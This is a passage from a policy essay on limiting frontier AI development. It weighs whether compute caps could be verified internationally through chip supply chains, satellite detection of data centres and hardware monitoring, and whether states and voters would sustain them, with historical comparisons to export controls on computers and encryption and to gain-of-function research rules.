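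A slowdown could also lead to a sudden jump in capabilities when it ends. The AI Futures Project raises this danger for long international agreements, during which companies might stockpile chips that they could quickly turn to training. Something similar may have happened by accident at OpenAI, if gw is right that the company applied two years of pretraining research at once. A government that ended a pause abruptly could cause such a jump across the industry, so it would need to relax the limits gradually.

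Finally, a government could abuse the power to decide how fast companies may develop AI by favouring a political ally, punishing a critic or keeping the strongest models for itself. The AI Futures Project considers the risk ceiling most vulnerable to such abuse, because it depends on assessors' opinions and it would be hard to prove that an unfavourable opinion was biased. Fixed compute shares would apply equally to every large developer. An official could still take a bribe to ignore a violation, but investigators could compare the company's records with the rule. The export controls of June 2026, which officials imposed and lifted without publishing a standard, show that the concern is realistic.

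SB 27's published percentage is easy for everyone to check, but the Office of Emergency Services could change it every three months and impose other limits on progress. Legislators could reduce the danger of that discretion by setting a range in the law and requiring the agency to publish its reasons. These changes would slow the process somewhat, and the bill's supporters already fear that it is too slow.

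## Could a limit be verified and sustained across countries?

California can cap AI research at the few companies under its jurisdiction, but not at a laboratory in Hangzhou. A limit on general capability would last only if every country able to build frontier models accepted it and could check that the others were complying.

In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), Steven Koonin, a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution and a former under secretary at the US Department of Energy, doubts that a worldwide limit on developing more capable models could be verified and sustained. He accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI within their own borders. But he argues that outsiders can't observe the development of models, that countries abandon restraint when it starts to hurt them, and that AI's benefits are so broad that voters would not give them up for long.

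### Can outsiders see AI development?

Koonin compares AI with nuclear and biological weapons. Nuclear weapons require enrichment plants or reactors, and materials that inspectors can weigh. Biological weapons leave fewer traces, but companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and spies might notice a government vaccinating its people against an unusual disease. He argues that AI development leaves no comparable traces and can happen in a bedroom or a bunker. Data centres also run weather forecasts, anyone can rent chips, and a finished model is a file that takes seconds to copy.

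He is right about finished models but mostly wrong about training new frontier ones, which takes chips that very few companies can make. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that each type of dual-use nuclear equipment under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. For example, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all the advanced processors. Inspectors at a few factories could count new chips as they left.

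Most of the chips also end up in a few places. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% in China. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Koonin's description of frontier development as the work of "dozens of nations and hundreds of institutions" fits AI research in general but not the largest training runs.

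Large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI, a research group, has used satellite images and permits to track 86 sites with 44% of global AI computing power, according to its *AI data centers*. One is a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents (an H100 is a widely used Nvidia training chip), partly from its visible cooling equipment. Epoch AI did this without inspectors or spies, so governments could presumably do better.

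### How small a data centre could escape notice?

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how detection gets harder as a data centre shrinks. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which looks odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. In a test, one program that searched satellite images found every known data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that. Power records help less, because smelters and paper mills also use a lot of electricity around the clock.

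How much this matters depends on what the agreement forbids. The last two columns of this table are based on the assumption that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of an H100's maximum.

| H100-equivalents | Visible signs | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building | 3 days | 9.5 months |
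| 1,000 | Chillers like those on a hotel or supermarket | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | Almost none; the site fits in a 12-metre container | 9.5 months | 79 years |

A ban on training above 10^26 FLOP, the usual American threshold, therefore looks enforceable for now, because training at that scale in a reasonable time requires a site that satellites can find. MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 is much harder to enforce, because someone could exceed it within a year using a container of chips. Koonin's example of an undetectable project is a model with 70 billion parameters. Training one on 15 trillion tokens would take 2,000 chips about three months, so he is probably right that satellites would miss it. As training methods improve, more of the runs that worry governments will be this small.

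A larger data centre could escape detection if a government deliberately hid it. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to conceal 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they can't rule it out. They cite figures that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and they expect further work to reduce the number unaccounted for to about a million. If these were as fast as H100s, a single site with all of them could reach 10^26 FLOP in three days. It would need about a gigawatt of electricity, so its power use would be a better clue than the missing chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines hiding data centres underwater, and notes that nobody had seriously investigated whether such sites could be detected.

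Current chip controls have not stopped smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's AI computing power. But smuggling also leaves evidence in trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

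### What could inspectors check inside a data centre?

Finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 ways to monitor, verify or control the use of chips, and rates how close each is to working. These are some of the main ones:

| Readiness | Method | What it can detect or do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
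| Available now | Classifying work on cloud computers | Recognise AI training, with 95% accuracy in tests | Little evidence that it works on customers who disguise their training |
| Available now | Monitoring electricity | Find large, steady loads | Climate simulations can look similar |
| Available now | Visiting the site | Check the equipment and records | Takes many inspectors, who can't watch continuously |
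| Near term | Locating chips by signal timing | Show roughly where a chip is | Doesn't show what the chip is doing |
| Needs research | Counting operations on the chip | Measure training compute directly | No working prototype |
| Needs research | Proof of training | Check a declared run against its records | Says nothing about undeclared runs |
| Needs research | Off-switches in chips | Stop a chip whose licence has expired | Importing countries would object to foreign control |
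| Speculative | Approval by several governments | Block a run until all of them sign | No prototype |

A trusted server can check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply, because no signal travels faster than light. The server sends the chip a coded question, and the chip returns an answer that only it could produce. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip can't be more than 1,500 km away. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

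Proof of training works like an audit. The developer saves copies of the model's weights at intervals and records which data it used between them. An inspector then picks an interval, repeats that part of the training and checks whether the result matches the next saved copy. The inspector could therefore verify the developer's account of the run without repeating all of it.

Ansari finds that the methods a treaty would need most are the least developed. Counters built into chips, for instance, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, so they could be in wide use between about 2031 and 2034. Ansari worries that chipmaking may have spread to more countries by then. That looks less urgent, at least for China, given Epoch AI's figures. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It estimates that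 even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of advanced memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Governments would not have to wait for these chips. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system in which every large group of chips sits in a monitored building with inspectors and tamper-proof cameras. If the inspectors couldn't tell what some chips were doing, they could have those chips switched off. A complete shutdown is therefore the easiest limit to verify. People would find it easiest to accept a limit that lets data centres serve customers but not train models, but it is much harder to verify that a data centre isn't secretly training one.

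Supporters are fairly open about how unfinished these systems are. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide "pause button" that combines chip registries, production limits and caps built into the hardware, but concedes that some of it is not ready to use. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes Chinese and Western scholars, says that the methods it discusses vary in maturity and need more testing.

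### Open-weight models and published methods

All these checks depend on tracking chips, and people need far fewer chips to run or adapt a model than to train a frontier one. A treaty could stop the next open-weight model from being much better than the last, but nobody can recall the copies of a model once its developer has published the weights.

Published methods also weaken the checks, because someone who obtains enough chips can start from years of public research on how to train a model and improve on it with little compute. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the innovations behind two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small in the world. But ideas that work in small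 experiments often fail in large models, so researchers who want to advance the frontier eventually need more chips and become easier to detect.

Some published research also makes training harder to detect. According to Ansari, start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents and connected by ordinary internet links. A developer could also split a run among several cloud companies so that each saw only a small job. It is unclear whether either technique can be used to train the most advanced models.

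Monitoring chips reveals little about small experiments, so Scher focuses on monitoring researchers. Perhaps tens of thousands of them have skills relevant to the frontier, which is few enough for interviews, resident auditors and rewards for whistleblowers to be practical. The American securities regulator, for example, gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher guesses that a ban would reduce frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, mainly because most people and investors avoid illegal work. This estimate may stop holding as AI takes over the research, since copies of a model are much harder to find than employees.

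Koonin's detection argument therefore holds for existing models and small-scale research, and it will hold for more training runs as they shrink. For now it fails for the largest runs, where new dangerous abilities are most likely to appear first.

### Would countries keep their promises?

Koonin's second argument is that countries keep agreements only when compliance demands little of them. He cites three rounds of climate agreements, which fell far short of their goals because the sacrifices were immediate while the benefits were distant and shared with countries that did nothing. He expects an AI agreement to fare worse because AI also brings military power. He argues that democracies would comply openly while authoritarian states secretly did as they liked.

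The climate comparison is imperfect because a country that burns coal gets the full benefit and suffers only part of the damage, while a country that lost control of a powerful AI system could destroy itself along with everyone else. Suppose a government values winning the AI race at 1, an even balance with its rival at 0, and a catastrophe at −10. If p is the chance that racing ends in catastrophe, the expected value of breaking an agreement is (1 − p) − 10p, or 1 − 11p. This is negative if p is more than about 9%, so a government that believed the risk was higher would want to keep the agreement out of self-interest.

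If the rival is racing anyway, a country that stays out removes only part of the danger and may lose the race. Even a government that took the danger seriously might cheat if it suspected the other side of cheating. Much of the self-interest problem is therefore a verification problem, and the rest is disagreement about the risk. If leaders in either country put the risk at 1%, as many people would, better inspections would not persuade them to stop.

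Belfield suggests selling advanced chips only to countries that accept inspections, which would give them a further reason to comply. This could work well on countries that import their chips. It would work less well on China, which is already subject to American export controls and is building its own chip industry. An agreement to freeze AI capabilities at their current level would also preserve the American lead, which Chinese leaders might refuse to accept, and American leaders would have to give up the chance to extend it.

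Koonin notes that others writing for Hoover take the danger as seriously as he does but propose different remedies. The historian Niall Ferguson wants the United States and China to ease their rivalry by negotiating arms control for AI. A group that includes Philip Zelikow and Eric Schmidt doubts that past arms treaties are a good model and proposes that allied countries build defences together.

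The United States and China have started talking about AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* traces the talks to the presidents' summit in Beijing in May 2026, and reports that China announced a formal dialogue on AI while Washington initially issued no matching statement. In September the two countries agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Their next exchange was due by November, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that both presidents want people to make major military decisions, but neither side has explained how this would work.

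GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) takes an optimistic view of these steps, arguing that the major powers are beginning to agree on the most catastrophic dangers. But none of the steps limits what either country may build, so they don't yet test whether either would accept a restriction that required a significant sacrifice.

They fit Koonin's advice to seek narrow agreements, for example on autonomous weapons, AI-designed biological weapons and attacks on nuclear command systems. He argues that giving up these uses would sacrifice few benefits and that compliance would be easier to check. The second claim is doubtful, because satellites can't show whether an officer or a computer chose a target, and a laboratory could design a pathogen on a few chips. A training run on 100,000 chips is easier to detect than either. His best example is screening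 orders for synthetic DNA, because inspectors can check a physical product from a limited number of suppliers.

### Would people give up the benefits?

Koonin's third argument is that no government could hold out indefinitely against the combined domestic opposition to giving up AI development. Giving up nuclear weapons took away nothing that most citizens used, but he says that stopping AI development would mean worse cancer diagnosis, slower drug discovery and lower crop yields. Cancer doctors, farmers and programmers would all oppose it.

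This is a strong argument against switching AI off, but most proposals, including MIRI's draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), would leave existing models running. Radiologists could keep using the same software to read scans, and programmers the same coding assistants, so they would lose only future improvements.

That loss would be small at first and grow every year. Hospitals and farms are still learning to use the models they have, so they might lose little from a one-year pause. After ten years, the loss could include medicines that a better model would have helped discover. Programmers would notice sooner, since they tend to adopt new models quickly. Koonin's objection is therefore weak against a short pause and much stronger against a permanent limit.

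Keeping existing models in use could reduce the political difficulty of a limit, but it also makes cheating easier. The data centres would stay open, with their chips and skilled staff, and inspectors would have to confirm that none of the work was secret training.

Polls suggest that voters may be more willing to slow down than Koonin expects. He argues that Americans who distrust AI object to how companies and officials use it, not to the country's position at the frontier. But in an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said development was too fast, and only 8% said it was too slow.

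People who say AI is moving too fast may still object when a pause delays a treatment they need, or when a rival country moves ahead. Opponents would also be better organised than the public, since a few companies own most of the chips and have spent heavily expecting better models. A worldwide limit would also need support in countries with different attitudes to AI. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America.

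### Computer speed, encryption and dangerous viruses

Governments have tried before to restrict technologies with many good uses. Three American cases are especially useful because official rules and orders record how the restrictions changed.

**Computer speed.** During and after the Cold War, the United States required licences to export fast computers, which could help other countries design weapons or break codes. In the 1990s it measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. From January 1996, a company needed a licence to sell a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a military buyer in a group of countries that included China and Russia. Ordinary computers soon approached that speed, and officials raised the limit for that group to 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in 2001 and 190,000 in 2002.

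Buyers could also connect several slower machines that needed no licence. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, concluded in December 2000 that this was one reason the system was ineffective. In April 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with a measure based on high-precision calculations, which gave extra weight to the vector processors common in specialised supercomputers. It has since repeatedly raised the limit under the new measure too.

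A fixed compute threshold for AI comes under similar pressure when ordinary products reach it. But the old rules were meant only to keep other countries behind, and American companies could build computers of any speed. A cap on AI capability would bind the leaders too, and its compute limit would have to fall over time instead of rising. Also, far fewer companies make advanced AI chips than could assemble a fast computer in the 1990s.

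**Encryption** scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the American government controlled exports of most strong encryption as if it were a weapon, and generally let companies sell mass-market software abroad only with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a determined attacker to try them all. Banks and software companies wanted stronger keys to make online business safe, while police and intelligence agencies feared losing access to messages.

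Executive Order 13026 moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's less restrictive export list in November 1996. Companies could then export 56-bit keys, which have 65,536 times as many possible values as 40-bit keys, if they promised to develop ways for the authorities to recover keys. In January 2000 the department allowed exports of consumer products with keys of any length after a technical review. By then the restrictions were hard to enforce. Supporters of the encryption program PGP had printed its code in books, which they could legally export, and volunteers abroad had scanned the pages back into computers. A federal appeals panel had also ruled that the limits on publishing code violated free speech, although the court later withdrew that decision to rehear the case.

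Open-weight models raise much the same problem. CFG's *Double-edged tech* notes that the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among 42 countries, leaves out software "generally available to the public", an exemption that might cover a model anyone can download. The comparison with encryption works less well for models that companies keep private. A competent programmer can write a strong encryption program from a published description, but reproducing a frontier model takes thousands of chips, even with a description of how it was built.

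**Gain-of-function research.** Some biologists alter viruses to learn which changes would make them more dangerous. This work can help with vaccines and early warnings, but it could also cause an outbreak. In October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses cause worse disease in mammals or spread more easily among them through the air. The pause also covered studies that many scientists considered safe and useful, and the National Institutes of Health soon allowed some of them to continue.

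In December 2017 the health department replaced the pause with individual reviews of research on "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". These were viruses and other agents that had been made more transmissible or more harmful, and that were likely to spread widely and cause serious disease in people. Scientists could therefore make a virus more infectious, which is "gain of function" in the ordinary sense, without a review if the virus seemed unlikely to threaten people. In 2021 Senator Rand Paul accused Anthony Fauci, a senior health official, of funding gain-of-function research on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan. Fauci replied that the work did not meet the official definition, and much of their argument was about what the term meant.

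In 2024 the government wrote a broader policy, with two categories of research, that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, directing officials to replace the policy within 120 days and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in the meantime. The order introduced another definition of that research, so after more than ten years the government was still deciding which experiments to restrict.

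Officials funded much of this research and could stop it by withholding grants, whereas private companies fund most frontier AI development. The experiments were also a small part of biology, and few people outside the field depended on them. Even with these advantages, officials could not settle on a lasting definition. Scher's 28 ways to verify a ban on frontier AI research do not define which research the ban would cover, and inspectors would need that definition before they could use any of them.
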